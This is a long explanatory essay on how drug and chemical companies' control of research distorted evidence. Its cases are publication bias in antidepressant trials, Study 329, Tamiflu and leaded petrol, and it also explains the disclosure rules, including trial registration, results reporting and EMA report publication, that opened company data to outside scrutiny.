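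The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, which were negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they had succeeded, and only three were reported accurately. A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48, or 94 per cent, appeared successful. The FDA had judged 51 per cent of the 74 trials positive.

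Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so a few trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in those articles. Journal editors are less likely to be responsible for the 11 misleading articles. Nine omitted the failed primary outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than a positive result.

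### How missing trials raise the average

To combine trials that use different scales, researchers convert each result into an effect size:

effect size = (average improvement on the drug − average improvement on placebo) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much patients' scores vary. Suppose it is 8 points on the Hamilton scale, a common measure of depression. If patients on the drug improve by 2.5 points more than patients on placebo, the effect size is 2.5 ÷ 8, or 0.31. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

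Turner and colleagues also found an effect size of 0.31 when they combined all 74 trials from the FDA's files. The typical trial had about 150 patients. If half take the drug and half the placebo, the result is statistically significant only when the measured effect is about 0.32 or more. A drug with a true effect of 0.31 would therefore fail about half its trials by chance, which is close to what the FDA's files show. If journals print only the successes, every printed effect is at least 0.32, so the average is too high even though each article is accurate.

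Turner's figures make it possible to separate the effect of missing trials from the effect of misleading articles. According to the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. The published trials included 73 per cent of the patients, so a simple average weighted by patients gives

0.73 × 0.37 + 0.27 × 0.15 = 0.31

Leaving out the unpublished trials raises the average effect size from 0.31 to 0.37. The average in the published articles was 0.41, and the remaining 0.04 came from reporting those trials more favourably than the FDA had. The missing trials account for roughly 60 per cent of the inflation. On a Hamilton scale with a standard deviation of 8, the apparent benefit grew from about 2.5 points to 3.3.

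All 12 drugs looked better in the journals than in the files, by between 11 and 69 per cent. Each still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials, so the published benefit was real but exaggerated.

### The newer antidepressants

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA's files held 30 trials with 13,747 patients. Half were positive, and all 15 of those appeared as positive. Of the 15 others, seven appeared as failures. That is 47 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the older drugs. (The 11 per cent is 4 trials of 37, whereas the 2008 article had counted 3 of 36. The improvement is large either way.)

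Six of the remaining eight trials were never published, and five of those tested one drug, vilazodone. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, were published only in a joint article that used a different method of handling patients who dropped out. Its abstract reported a significant benefit, but the fifth page of the results reported that each trial had failed on its own. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the primary results in the FDA's files, the effect size was 0.10 and not significant.

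The newer drugs' average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals, an inflation of 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. As a share of the FDA figure, the inflation fell less, from about a third to about a fifth, because the newer drugs had weaker effects. When Turner and colleagues counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the average was 0.33 in both sources, so the inflation disappeared. But the FDA approves the doses that do well, so this count leaves out many of the results a company would have most reason to hide.

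Laws requiring trials to be registered and their results reported took effect between the two groups of drugs. Turner and colleagues think these laws played a major part in the change, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough to cause it. All eight badly reported trials came from two drugs, while the articles on the other two, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, matched the files. With only four drugs, the change could partly reflect the habits of a few companies. The study also covers only benefits, not harms.

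Failed antidepressant trials are still common. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Gepirone (EXXUA)*, the FDA approved the antidepressant gepirone in 2023 after rejecting it three times, and most of its trials before approval had shown no benefit. Doctors who see only the successful trials of such a drug will expect too much of it.

### Good methods and biased results

Antidepressants might be an unusually bad case, since their effects are small and patients on placebo often improve. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. Their review combined 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies.

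Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the difference in results and low for the difference in conclusions. They had too little data on harms to say anything useful about them.

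An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), is often cited for a much larger figure, an odds ratio of 4.05. Odds ratios exaggerate differences when the outcome is common. With the same starting point of 50 in 100, an odds ratio of 4.05 gives about 80 in 100, which is 1.6 times as many, not four times.

Neither review found that company trials were badly done. In the 2017 review, sponsored studies were as sound as others in how they assigned patients to treatments and as thorough in following them up. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting the drug. That isn't surprising, because companies have the money to run trials properly and know a regulator will look at them.

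So an expert can find nothing wrong with a trial's method and still miss the bias. The usual checklists cover whether the researchers answered their question properly, but not whether a different comparison would have been more useful to patients or how many other trials of the same drug the company has left unpublished. All 37 positive antidepressant trials in Turner's first study could have passed such a check, and the journals would still have misled readers.

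Lundh and colleagues did find that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched the studies' own results only 0.83 times as often as in other studies, which is one weakness readers can spot for themselves. Only six papers had looked at this.

### Whether companies simply pick better drugs

At least some of the gap could arise without bias, because companies choose to test drugs that are more likely to succeed. A company will spend $20 million on a trial only if earlier work suggests that the drug will work, whereas a public funder may pay for a trial because nobody knows whether it will.

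In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) tested whether a trial's funding affects how effective psychiatric drugs appear. Different funders have often paid for trials of the same pair of drugs, so the quality of the drugs can't explain differences between those trials. ScienceBlog gives the example of Wyeth's Effexor and Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Wyeth alone, but in only one of three with other funding.

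Three trials are very few, but Oostrom found the same pattern across the wider data: a drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. Differences in dose, length, size and patients did not explain this. Publication bias explained an important part of it, which fits Turner's results, and registering trials in advance may reduce that bias. This is good evidence against the explanation that companies simply pick better drugs to test in psychiatry, though they may well do so in other fields.

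Heart medicine may be different. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between company funding and the size of effects in cardiovascular trials, with a ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference. One possible reason is that deaths and heart attacks leave less room for interpretation than mood does. But companies had funded 88 per cent of the trials, so the study had few others to compare them with and could easily have missed a real difference. As companies take over more of a field's trials, outsiders have fewer independent results with which to measure the bias.

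A similar problem affects the trials that doctors and researchers cite most. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 company-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those funded by industry alone and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so these percentages are weak evidence of bias. But only five of the 409 trials made their data directly available to others, which makes it hard to check the results for bias.

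### Study 329

In one trial of an antidepressant for teenagers, court cases and a later reanalysis of the original data exposed most of the choices described above.

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), began Study 329 in 1994 to test its drug paroxetine, sold as Paxil. Doctors at 12 academic centres in the United States and Canada gave 275 depressed patients aged 12 to 18 either paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The protocol's two primary outcomes were the average fall in score on the Hamilton depression scale and the share of patients whose score at least halved or fell to 8 or below. A four-point difference from placebo would count as large enough to matter to patients.

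Paroxetine did not do significantly better than placebo on either measure. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, and the 1.6-point difference between paroxetine and placebo could easily have been due to chance. About 67 per cent of patients responded to paroxetine and 55 per cent to placebo.

The comparison with imipramine was also doubtful. Patients on imipramine took an average of 206 milligrams a day, a high dose for adolescents, and about a third of them left the trial because of side effects. The average in six of the company's own adult trials had been 140 milligrams. Whatever the reason for the higher dose, it made paroxetine look easier to tolerate.

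In 2001 Martin Keller and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents. The article's only significant results were for four outcomes that were not in the trial protocol. According to the drug company's internal report, these outcomes were part of an analysis plan written about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Researchers who later reanalysed the trial repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it.

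A writer at a medical communications company wrote every draft of the article from a summary of SmithKline Beecham's report, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. Keller and his co-authors thanked her in the article for "editorial assistance". SmithKline Beecham then sent copies of the article to doctors. In an internal document that became public in 2004, the company acknowledged that neither Study 329 nor a second trial had shown that the drug worked in minors, and proposed publishing the favourable parts of Study 329.

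A careful reader of the published article could have seen part of the problem. In 2003, two critics, Jureidini and Tonkin, wrote to the journal that paroxetine had not beaten placebo on either primary outcome, citing the article's own table, but their letter changed little. The blog 1boringoldman quotes the letter in *the lesson of Study 329*.

The courts had more effect. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the New York attorney general sued GSK for fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. GSK settled and had to post its trial results online, which later let Sugarman, Loree and colleagues analyse a complete set of the company's paroxetine trials (*The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*, 2014). In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges over several drugs. The charges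 included promoting Paxil for adolescents, for whom the FDA had never approved it, and helping to prepare and distribute a misleading journal article, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026).

### Reading the records through a periscope

In 2013 a group of researchers asked companies to correct their misreported trials, and offered to do it themselves if the companies wouldn't. GSK declined to correct the article on Study 329, writing that it reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors and was not false, fraudulent or misleading. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) then reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol.

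Their figures on whether the drug worked matched those in GSK's own report, which was already on the company's website. The dispute was only about which outcomes counted, and the report was enough to settle it.

Harms were much harder to check. The 2001 article listed 265 adverse events on paroxetine and the company's report listed 338, while Le Noury and colleagues counted 481. The gap is partly because Le Noury and colleagues included events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug, and partly because the article left out any event that affected fewer than 5 per cent of patients. That threshold can hide a common problem. If agitation affects 10 per cent of patients but doctors record it under "anxiety", "nervousness" and "agitation", each label may fall below 5 per cent and be left out.

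The labels mattered most for suicidal behaviour. The article and the report had put most of it under "emotional lability", a phrase that few doctors would take to mean a suicide attempt. The article listed five patients with suicidal behaviour on paroxetine and one on placebo, and the report listed seven and one. Le Noury and colleagues found 11 and two.

To go further, they needed the forms that doctors had filled in for each patient. GSK made all 275 available, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop that the team called the "periscope". It showed one page at a time, and they could not print, annotate or sort the pages. In practice only one person could do the reading, and 93 forms took about a thousand hours. At least a thousand pages were missing.

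The team checked the forms of patients who had dropped out or become suicidal. In the forms for patients on paroxetine, it found 23 adverse events, 12 of them psychiatric, that the company had not copied into its tables. The team also changed the recorded reasons for leaving the trial. The reanalysis listed five patients on paroxetine as leaving because of suicidal behaviour during the first eight weeks, while the company's tables listed none.

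Le Noury and colleagues were not neutral. One coauthor, David Healy, had been an expert witness against GSK in cases about paroxetine, and a law firm had paid another, Jon Jureidini, for advice on Study 329. They tried to limit bias by coding events without knowing which drug the patient had taken, and they posted their data for others to check. Three of the suicidal cases in the trial could be interpreted differently. Even if all three were on paroxetine and should not count, eight cases would remain on paroxetine and two on placebo, compared with seven and one in the company's own report.

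The remote system also weakened the reanalysis. Normally, two people code the same forms independently to guard against one reader's judgement, but the system prevented this. GSK had given outsiders access to every record, but the system made a full check impractical, and nobody knows what the other 182 forms contain.

The journal has never retracted the 2001 article. It attached an expression of concern in autumn 2025, shortly after a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, sued the journal's owner and publisher. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd had not shown that a journal article was a consumer product under the law he relied on. In April 2026, Retraction Watch reported that the journal had still not finished its own review. In August 2026, Gong, Zeng and colleagues were still checking trial data against their sources before combining them in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants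 for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, because reanalyses had found serious misreporting in influential trials.

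## How disclosure rules opened company drug data

The legal settlement that made GSK post its trial results applied only to GSK. Journals, legislators and regulators have since made industry-wide rules that apply at different stages of a trial.

### Registration before the first patient

Outsiders can't ask for a trial's results if they don't know the trial exists. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its member journals would publish a trial only if the sponsor had listed it in a public registry before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials starting from July 2005, and the registry entry had to state the treatment, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome.

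The editors had no legal power, but companies needed to publish in respected journals to convince doctors. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, rose from 13,153 to 22,714.

Registration exposes a switched outcome only if somebody compares the entry with the article. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues did so in 2009 for 323 trials in leading journals. Only 147 had an entry that named a clear primary outcome and predated the end of the trial, so the editors were often not enforcing their own rule. In 46 of those 147 trials, the article reported a different primary outcome from the registered one.

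Registration may still have changed what researchers report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials in advance. Better standard care could explain part of the drop, since it makes a new treatment's advantage harder to show.

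### What the FDA sees, and what it now releases

Before the FDA approves a drug, the company must submit its trial reports and patient data for the agency's statisticians to check. Submitting false data is a crime. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally relied on companies' own analyses.

This rule gets more complete data out of companies than any other, but the FDA keeps most of it confidential. The agency posts its reviews of the drugs it approves, which let Turner and colleagues check the antidepressant trials. When the agency rejected a drug, the public usually had only the company's account of the reasons. In 2015, FDA staff led by Peter Lurie compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases included 14 per cent of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported more deaths among treated patients, but only one press release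 mentioned this.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, which it had sent between 2020 and 2024. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) noted that all of them concerned products that were later approved, and that the vast majority were already in the agency's online files. The next release, in September, was more important because it contained 89 letters about applications that were pending or that companies had withdrawn. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) describes it as the first time the public could read such letters.

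The FDA also promised to release new letters promptly. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected* thought this might break the agency's own disclosure regulations. The FDA has since included a rule to permit such releases in its plans for 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. BioPharma Dive noted that redactions removed large parts of at least a few of the first letters. The letters also give the FDA's reasons without the underlying data, so readers can use them to correct a misleading press release but not to reanalyze the results.

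### Public results within a year

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires sponsors of most trials beyond the earliest phase to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that this duty covers both failed and successful trials, whether or not the product wins approval. The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation. But the detailed regulations did not take effect until 2017, and the first results under them were due in January 2018.

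DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre published the first full audit, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, in the *Lancet* in 2020. They downloaded the whole registry of more than 316,000 trials and used software to identify those the law covered. By September 2019, 4,209 trials were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (40.9 per cent) and, including late postings, for 63.8 per cent.

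Companies' odds of reporting a trial on time were about three times those of universities and hospitals, after allowing for differences such as the type of trial and the sponsor's experience. The US government had the worst record, with 31.4 per cent of its own trials reported on time. Sponsors that ran many trials also did far better than those that ran few, which suggests that many sponsors miss the deadline because they have no staff to do the paperwork.

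However, company trials that missed the deadline were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. This may be because companies report most results routinely and deliberately withhold a few, but DeVito and colleagues did not examine whether the missing results were unfavourable.

More recent figures are only a little better. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6 per cent of trials that very probably fall under the law have no results on the registry. The comparable figure in the *Lancet* audit was 36.2 per cent, though the two analyses selected trials differently. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed companies for suppressing bad results. However, some of the trials had public funding, and the *Lancet* audit gives little reason to think companies are the main offenders.

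The FDA has barely used its powers. DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any. It sent 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, and eight formal notices between 2021 and April 2026. None of the eight notices listed on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page had led to a fine. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026. The agency had earlier agreed to a petition to publish its preliminary notices but refused to start imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

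A sponsor can be fined only if it fails to act within 30 days of a formal notice from the FDA. A company can therefore withhold a result for years, wait to see whether the FDA sends a notice, and then post the result without paying a fine. The campaign group UAEM reports that sponsors who received a notice have nearly always posted their results. Few sponsors receive one, however, so the others have little reason to hurry.

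The European Union has had a similar law since 2022. Sponsors normally have a year from the end of a trial to submit a summary to the EU's registry, or six months if the trial included children. In May 2026, Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* covered the first 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, and had published no real results for the other 98. His team also found 47 supposed results documents that left out a primary outcome, the number of participants, or both, and that nobody seemed to have checked.

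Twenty health groups complained, and the regulators replied within about two weeks. EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) describes new email reminders to sponsors and a system that shows national regulators which results are missing. Only the national regulators can impose fines. In *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results*, TranspariMED welcomed the speed but asked for a public version of the monitoring data and checks of the documents. The United States spends up to $14.5 million a year on such checks.

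### Tamiflu

Summary results fill a few tables, but a company also writes a clinical study report for regulators, which can run to thousands of pages. The report includes the protocol, the definition of each outcome and detailed accounts of side effects. The dispute over Tamiflu, a flu drug made by the Swiss company Roche, showed how important those details can be.

Governments stockpiled Tamiflu for a flu pandemic partly because they expected it to keep people out of hospital. Britain alone spent £424 million. Much of the evidence came from a 2003 article by Laurent Kaiser and colleagues, some of them Roche employees. The article pooled ten company trials and reported 59 per cent fewer hospital admissions. Cochrane relied on it in a favourable review in 2006. In July 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, wrote to Cochrane that only two of the ten trials had appeared in journals,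 so nobody outside the company could check the rest.

Tom Jefferson and the other Cochrane reviewers asked Kaiser for the data, and he referred them to Roche. The company offered access if they signed a confidentiality agreement and kept its existence secret. The reviewers refused, and in December 2009 they published an update without the eight unpublished trials, concluding that the evidence on complications was too weak to rely on. Roche then promised to release full study reports but sent only the opening part of each. The reviewers got about 25,000 more pages from the EMA in 2011, and the *BMJ* put their correspondence with Roche online. Roche handed over the full reports in 2013, about four years after the first request.

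The review that followed in April 2014 used only the study reports, not journal articles. It included 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. It had no clear effect on hospital admissions, and it caused vomiting in about one in 22 people treated. Patients on Tamiflu had fewer reported cases of pneumonia, but the reports showed that many of those diagnoses were based on what patients said, with no X-ray or other confirmation. The benefit disappeared in trials that used a more detailed form to record pneumonia.

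Joanna Dobson and colleagues disagreed in 2015. With funding that came originally from Roche, they analysed individual patients' data from nine trials and counted only people with confirmed flu. Of those on Tamiflu, 0.6 per cent went into hospital, compared with 1.7 per cent on placebo. The Cochrane reviewers had objected to this kind of selection because Tamiflu may affect the antibody test that confirms flu, which would mean the two groups were no longer comparable. A larger analysis in 2023, of 15 trials in people with confirmed flu, found no significant reduction in admissions. The evidence is still against the claim that Tamiflu reduces hospital admissions, which helped sell the stockpiles, though a small benefit is possible.

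### European publication of clinical reports

The EMA began releasing study reports on request in 2010, after the European Ombudsman criticised it for refusing to give Danish researchers the reports on two obesity drugs. Under a later rule, Policy 0070, it publishes reports without a request. The company prepares a redacted copy, and the EMA decides which redactions to accept and puts the result on its website. It is meant to publish within 120 days of its expert committee's opinion on the drug, according to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data for medicinal products*.

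The policy covered applications made from January 2015, and the first reports appeared in October 2016. In December 2018 the EMA suspended it (Quigley, 2023, *Policy 0070 relaunch*) to save staff time while the agency moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. Apart from Covid products, publication restarted only for drugs assessed from September 2023, and at first only for new active substances. The agency planned to extend it in 2025 to most other new applications, including failed and withdrawn ones, but not generics.

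In 2025 EMA published 5,370 documents with 2.44 million pages, according to its *Annexes to the 2025 annual report of the European Medicines Agency*. They came from 92 applications, an average of about 26,500 pages each.

People can still request documents that the policy doesn't cover. The EMA received 732 such requests in 2025, including 336 from drug companies and 137 from universities and research institutes. At the end of the year, the EMA had not started on 421 requests. A researcher who needs an older report may wait a long time behind companies seeking information about their rivals.

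### Data on individual patients

Even a full study report contains the company's own analysis. To redo that analysis, researchers need each patient's data, which no general law requires companies to share with the public. Some companies share it voluntarily through an intermediary.

The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project started in 2011 with Medtronic's Infuse, a protein that makes bone grow after spinal surgery. Surgeons suspected that company-funded articles had left out its harms. Medtronic paid for a review and gave the patient data from its trials to two outside teams that Yale chose. In 2013 both teams concluded that Infuse was little or no better than a graft of the patient's own bone. One found that early articles had misrepresented its benefits and harms.

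In 2014 Johnson & Johnson gave YODA the power to decide who could use its trial data. Applicants submit a plan and sign an agreement on how they will use the data, and YODA publishes the plan. The company can comment on a request but can't veto it. Other companies use similar platforms, including the one GSK launched in 2013.

Demand was lower than supporters had hoped. Ann Marie Navar and colleagues examined three platforms, including YODA, and found that researchers had requested 505 of the 3,255 available trials by the end of 2015. Most wanted to study new questions rather than check the original results.

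Published reanalyses are rarer still. Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues searched the medical literature up to 2014 and found 37 reanalyses of patient-level data from randomised trials. Only five had entirely independent authors. Thirteen of the 37 reached a different conclusion about treatment, but a reanalysis that confirms the original is harder to publish, so the true share is probably lower. Florian Naudet and colleagues avoided that problem in 2018 by requesting the data behind 37 trials published in two journals that require data sharing. They obtained the data for 17 and fully reproduced the main results of 14. Of the other three, two contained errors that didn't change the conclusions, and one didn't describe its methods fully enough for anyone to repeat the analysis.

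Even though these platforms get little use, a company may be more careful with its analysis if it knows outsiders could rerun it. Nobody has measured how large that effect is.

### What companies objected to

Patient privacy is the most serious objection to disclosure. Removing names isn't enough, because a patient's age, country and rare disease may identify them. The EMA advises companies to keep the chance of identifying any patient at or below 0.09. Someone who looks the same in the data as ten other people has a 1 in 11 chance of being identified, or about 0.09, so companies group ages into bands and remove details until every patient has enough matches. This works poorly for rare diseases, because the trial may not include ten similar people. Patient-level data carry more risk, so the platforms usually let researchers analyse them only on a secure server. That protects patients but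 can make the work very slow, as it did in the reanalysis of Study 329.

Companies also argued that study reports contain commercial secrets, such as how they persuaded a regulator to accept a particular trial design. Two American firms, AbbVie and InterMune, sued the EMA in 2013 to stop it releasing their reports, but both cases ended without a ruling on that question. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled against two other companies, PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health. It held that study reports are not automatically confidential, and that a company must explain how disclosing a specific passage would harm it. In 2025 the EMA refused only 14 of the 475 requests it closed, ten of them on commercial grounds.

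Rivals did read the reports, as the companies predicted, but European and American laws bar them for several years from relying on another company's trial data to win approval, which prevents the most damaging use. Companies can still hide too much when nobody challenges their redactions. Citeline's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* describes whole pages blacked out in the EU's trial registry and reports concern that national regulators rarely object.

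Companies also worried about hostile reanalysis. A rival or a lawyer suing the company could test dozens of side effects, find one that looks worse by chance, and frighten patients off a good drug. To guard against this, YODA requires applicants to say in advance what they will test, just as registration requires companies to do.

### Why the rules could bind

Drug companies accepted more disclosure than other industries largely because the FDA will not approve a drug for sale in the United States if the company withholds its trial data. A company that fails to report results publicly risks only a fine, which the FDA has not imposed, and many companies report late or not at all. Refusing approval is also no threat once a company abandons a drug, which is when it has the least reason to publish.

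Trials are also easy to count. Each has a sponsor, a registration number, a start date and a date when results are due, so three researchers with a copy of the registry could check the compliance of every sponsor in the country. Outsiders can't check a company's laboratory experiments this way because they have no list of them. American law makes sponsors responsible for keeping their registry entries accurate, so they can't avoid responsibility by entering a wrong date. Trials are hard to run in secret, too, because they need patients, hospital doctors and ethics committees.

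The journal editors had power because they acted together. If only one journal had required registration, companies could have sent their papers to another. Once most of the leading journals adopted the rule, an unregistered trial lost much of its value as marketing. Refusing to publish a trial is a weaker threat when the company would rather not publish it anyway, so the laws on results were still necessary.

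The governments that stockpiled Tamiflu were among Roche's biggest customers, so they could also have helped by refusing to pay until independent reviewers had read the full reports. Instead, they bought the drug first, and the reviewers spent four years asking for the reports.

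## Chemical hazards that mainly the manufacturers had studied

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug until it has seen the trials, but for most of the twentieth century no American agency had that power over ordinary industrial chemicals. A manufacturer could sell a new compound without testing it, and if anyone did study the dangers, it was usually the manufacturer. Leaded petrol and the long-lasting fluorinated chemicals called PFAS are two well-documented cases. The lead industry's scientists published a great deal, but for decades outsiders had almost no other research to compare it with. The makers of PFAS kept much of their research in their own files.

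### How leaded petrol went on sale

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead in petrol stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. Doctors already knew that lead was a poison. In October 1922 a chemist, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The head of the division responsible for investigating objected that a study might take a year, and recommended relying on industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont, which was going to make the additive, about the danger, Midgley replied that nobody had done any experiments but that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead. Sales began in February 1923 (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985).

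GM expected the public to distrust a study of its own, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to do one. In 1923 the Bureau agreed not to talk to the press during the study, and in June 1924 it agreed to let GM comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, newly formed to sell the additive, asked for and received the right to approve them. GM itself still talked about the study publicly, and in July 1924 its research director told the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger from exhaust fumes.

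In October 1924 five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Reporters later uncovered more than 300 poisonings at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, which workers called "the House of the Butterflies" because victims snatched at insects that weren't there. The day after the fifth death at the Standard Oil plant, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that leaded petrol was not a danger to the public. New York City and several states banned it anyway. Cecil Drinker, a professor of public health at Harvard, told the Bureau that its report was inadequate.

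The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales. A committee of independent scientists then had about seven months to study the question. It examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities, some of whom had used leaded petrol for two years. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer use might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Sales resumed that year, but the government never funded the research.

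### Kehoe's rule

The industry paid for it instead, on the advice of Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati whom GM had hired in 1924. According to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998), the lead industry built and equipped his Kettering Laboratory, financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director.

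At the 1925 conference Kehoe promised that if anyone could show an actual danger to the public, the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once. Until then, he argued, nobody should throw away such a useful product because of an opinion. The historian Alan Loeb later called this the Kehoe Rule. It made the public bear the risk while the evidence was missing. If lead was harmful, the companies could go on selling it until someone proved the danger, and they employed Kehoe, who was doing most of the research.

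Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, wanted the reverse, a ban on general sale until somebody had proved the substance harmless. The lead industry replied, fairly, that nobody can prove a complete absence of harm. Henderson's rule would have worked only if an authority had decided how much testing was enough, as the FDA later did for drugs.

Kehoe's main scientific claim was that lead is a normal part of the human body. He had found lead both in workers who handled the additive and in his control group, men at the same plant who didn't handle it. When critics objected that the controls were exposed too, he tested villagers outside Mexico City and found lead in them too, but they cooked in and ate from pottery that contained it.

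A contaminated control group can make a large exposure look small. Suppose a person never exposed to industrial lead carries 1 unit of it, the controls carry 100, and the exposed workers carry 150. Researchers would conclude that the workers had 1.5 times the "normal" amount, when they had 150 times the natural amount. Testing more people would not help, because the controls would still be contaminated.

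In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998), Needleman writes that industry provided virtually all the money for lead research over the next 50 years and gave most of it to Kehoe. Kehoe described his laboratory as "the only source of new information" on safety standards for lead. There were also technical obstacles. Before the 1940s nobody could measure lead at low enough levels, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, and university laboratories were contaminated as well. Kehoe's original mistake may have been honest. His near-monopoly better explains why the mistake lasted 40 years, since hardly anyone else had the funds to repeat his work or a reason to doubt it.

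### Patterson's clean laboratory

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), came to the subject by accident while using lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. His measurements kept showing more lead than the rock samples could contain. He traced the excess to his chemicals, the air, and people's clothes and hair. To keep lead out, he filtered the air, purified his water and reagents, and put his staff in gowns and masks. He later measured polar snow with a thousand times less lead than the "pure" water most laboratories used as their zero-lead baseline.

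In a 1995 interview for Caltech's archives, *Clair Cameron Patterson Oral History Interview*, Patterson described how he estimated the natural level of lead. He used ocean sediments to work out how fast dissolved lead had reached the sea floor in the distant past. Rivers now seemed to be carrying about 100 times as much, though he thought other people's river measurements were poor. Seawater also had far more lead near the surface than lower down, which meant most of it had arrived recently. The lead burned in petrol was more than enough to account for it.

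His estimate for the human body used barium, a metal that behaves somewhat like calcium. Plants and animals take up calcium and leave most of the barium behind, so the ratio of barium to calcium falls at each step from rock to soil to food to people, by a factor of about 100 overall. Patterson reasoned that the ratio of lead to calcium should fall by about as much. But in modern people that ratio was about the same as in rock, so they had roughly 100 times as much lead as he expected.

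Patterson published this in 1965, arguing that the lead levels Kehoe called normal were only typical. Kehoe, one of the journal's reviewers, recommended publishing the paper so that readers could see how bad it was. Decades later, after comparing ancient Native American bones with modern ones, Patterson raised his estimate of modern lead levels to about 1,000 times the natural level.

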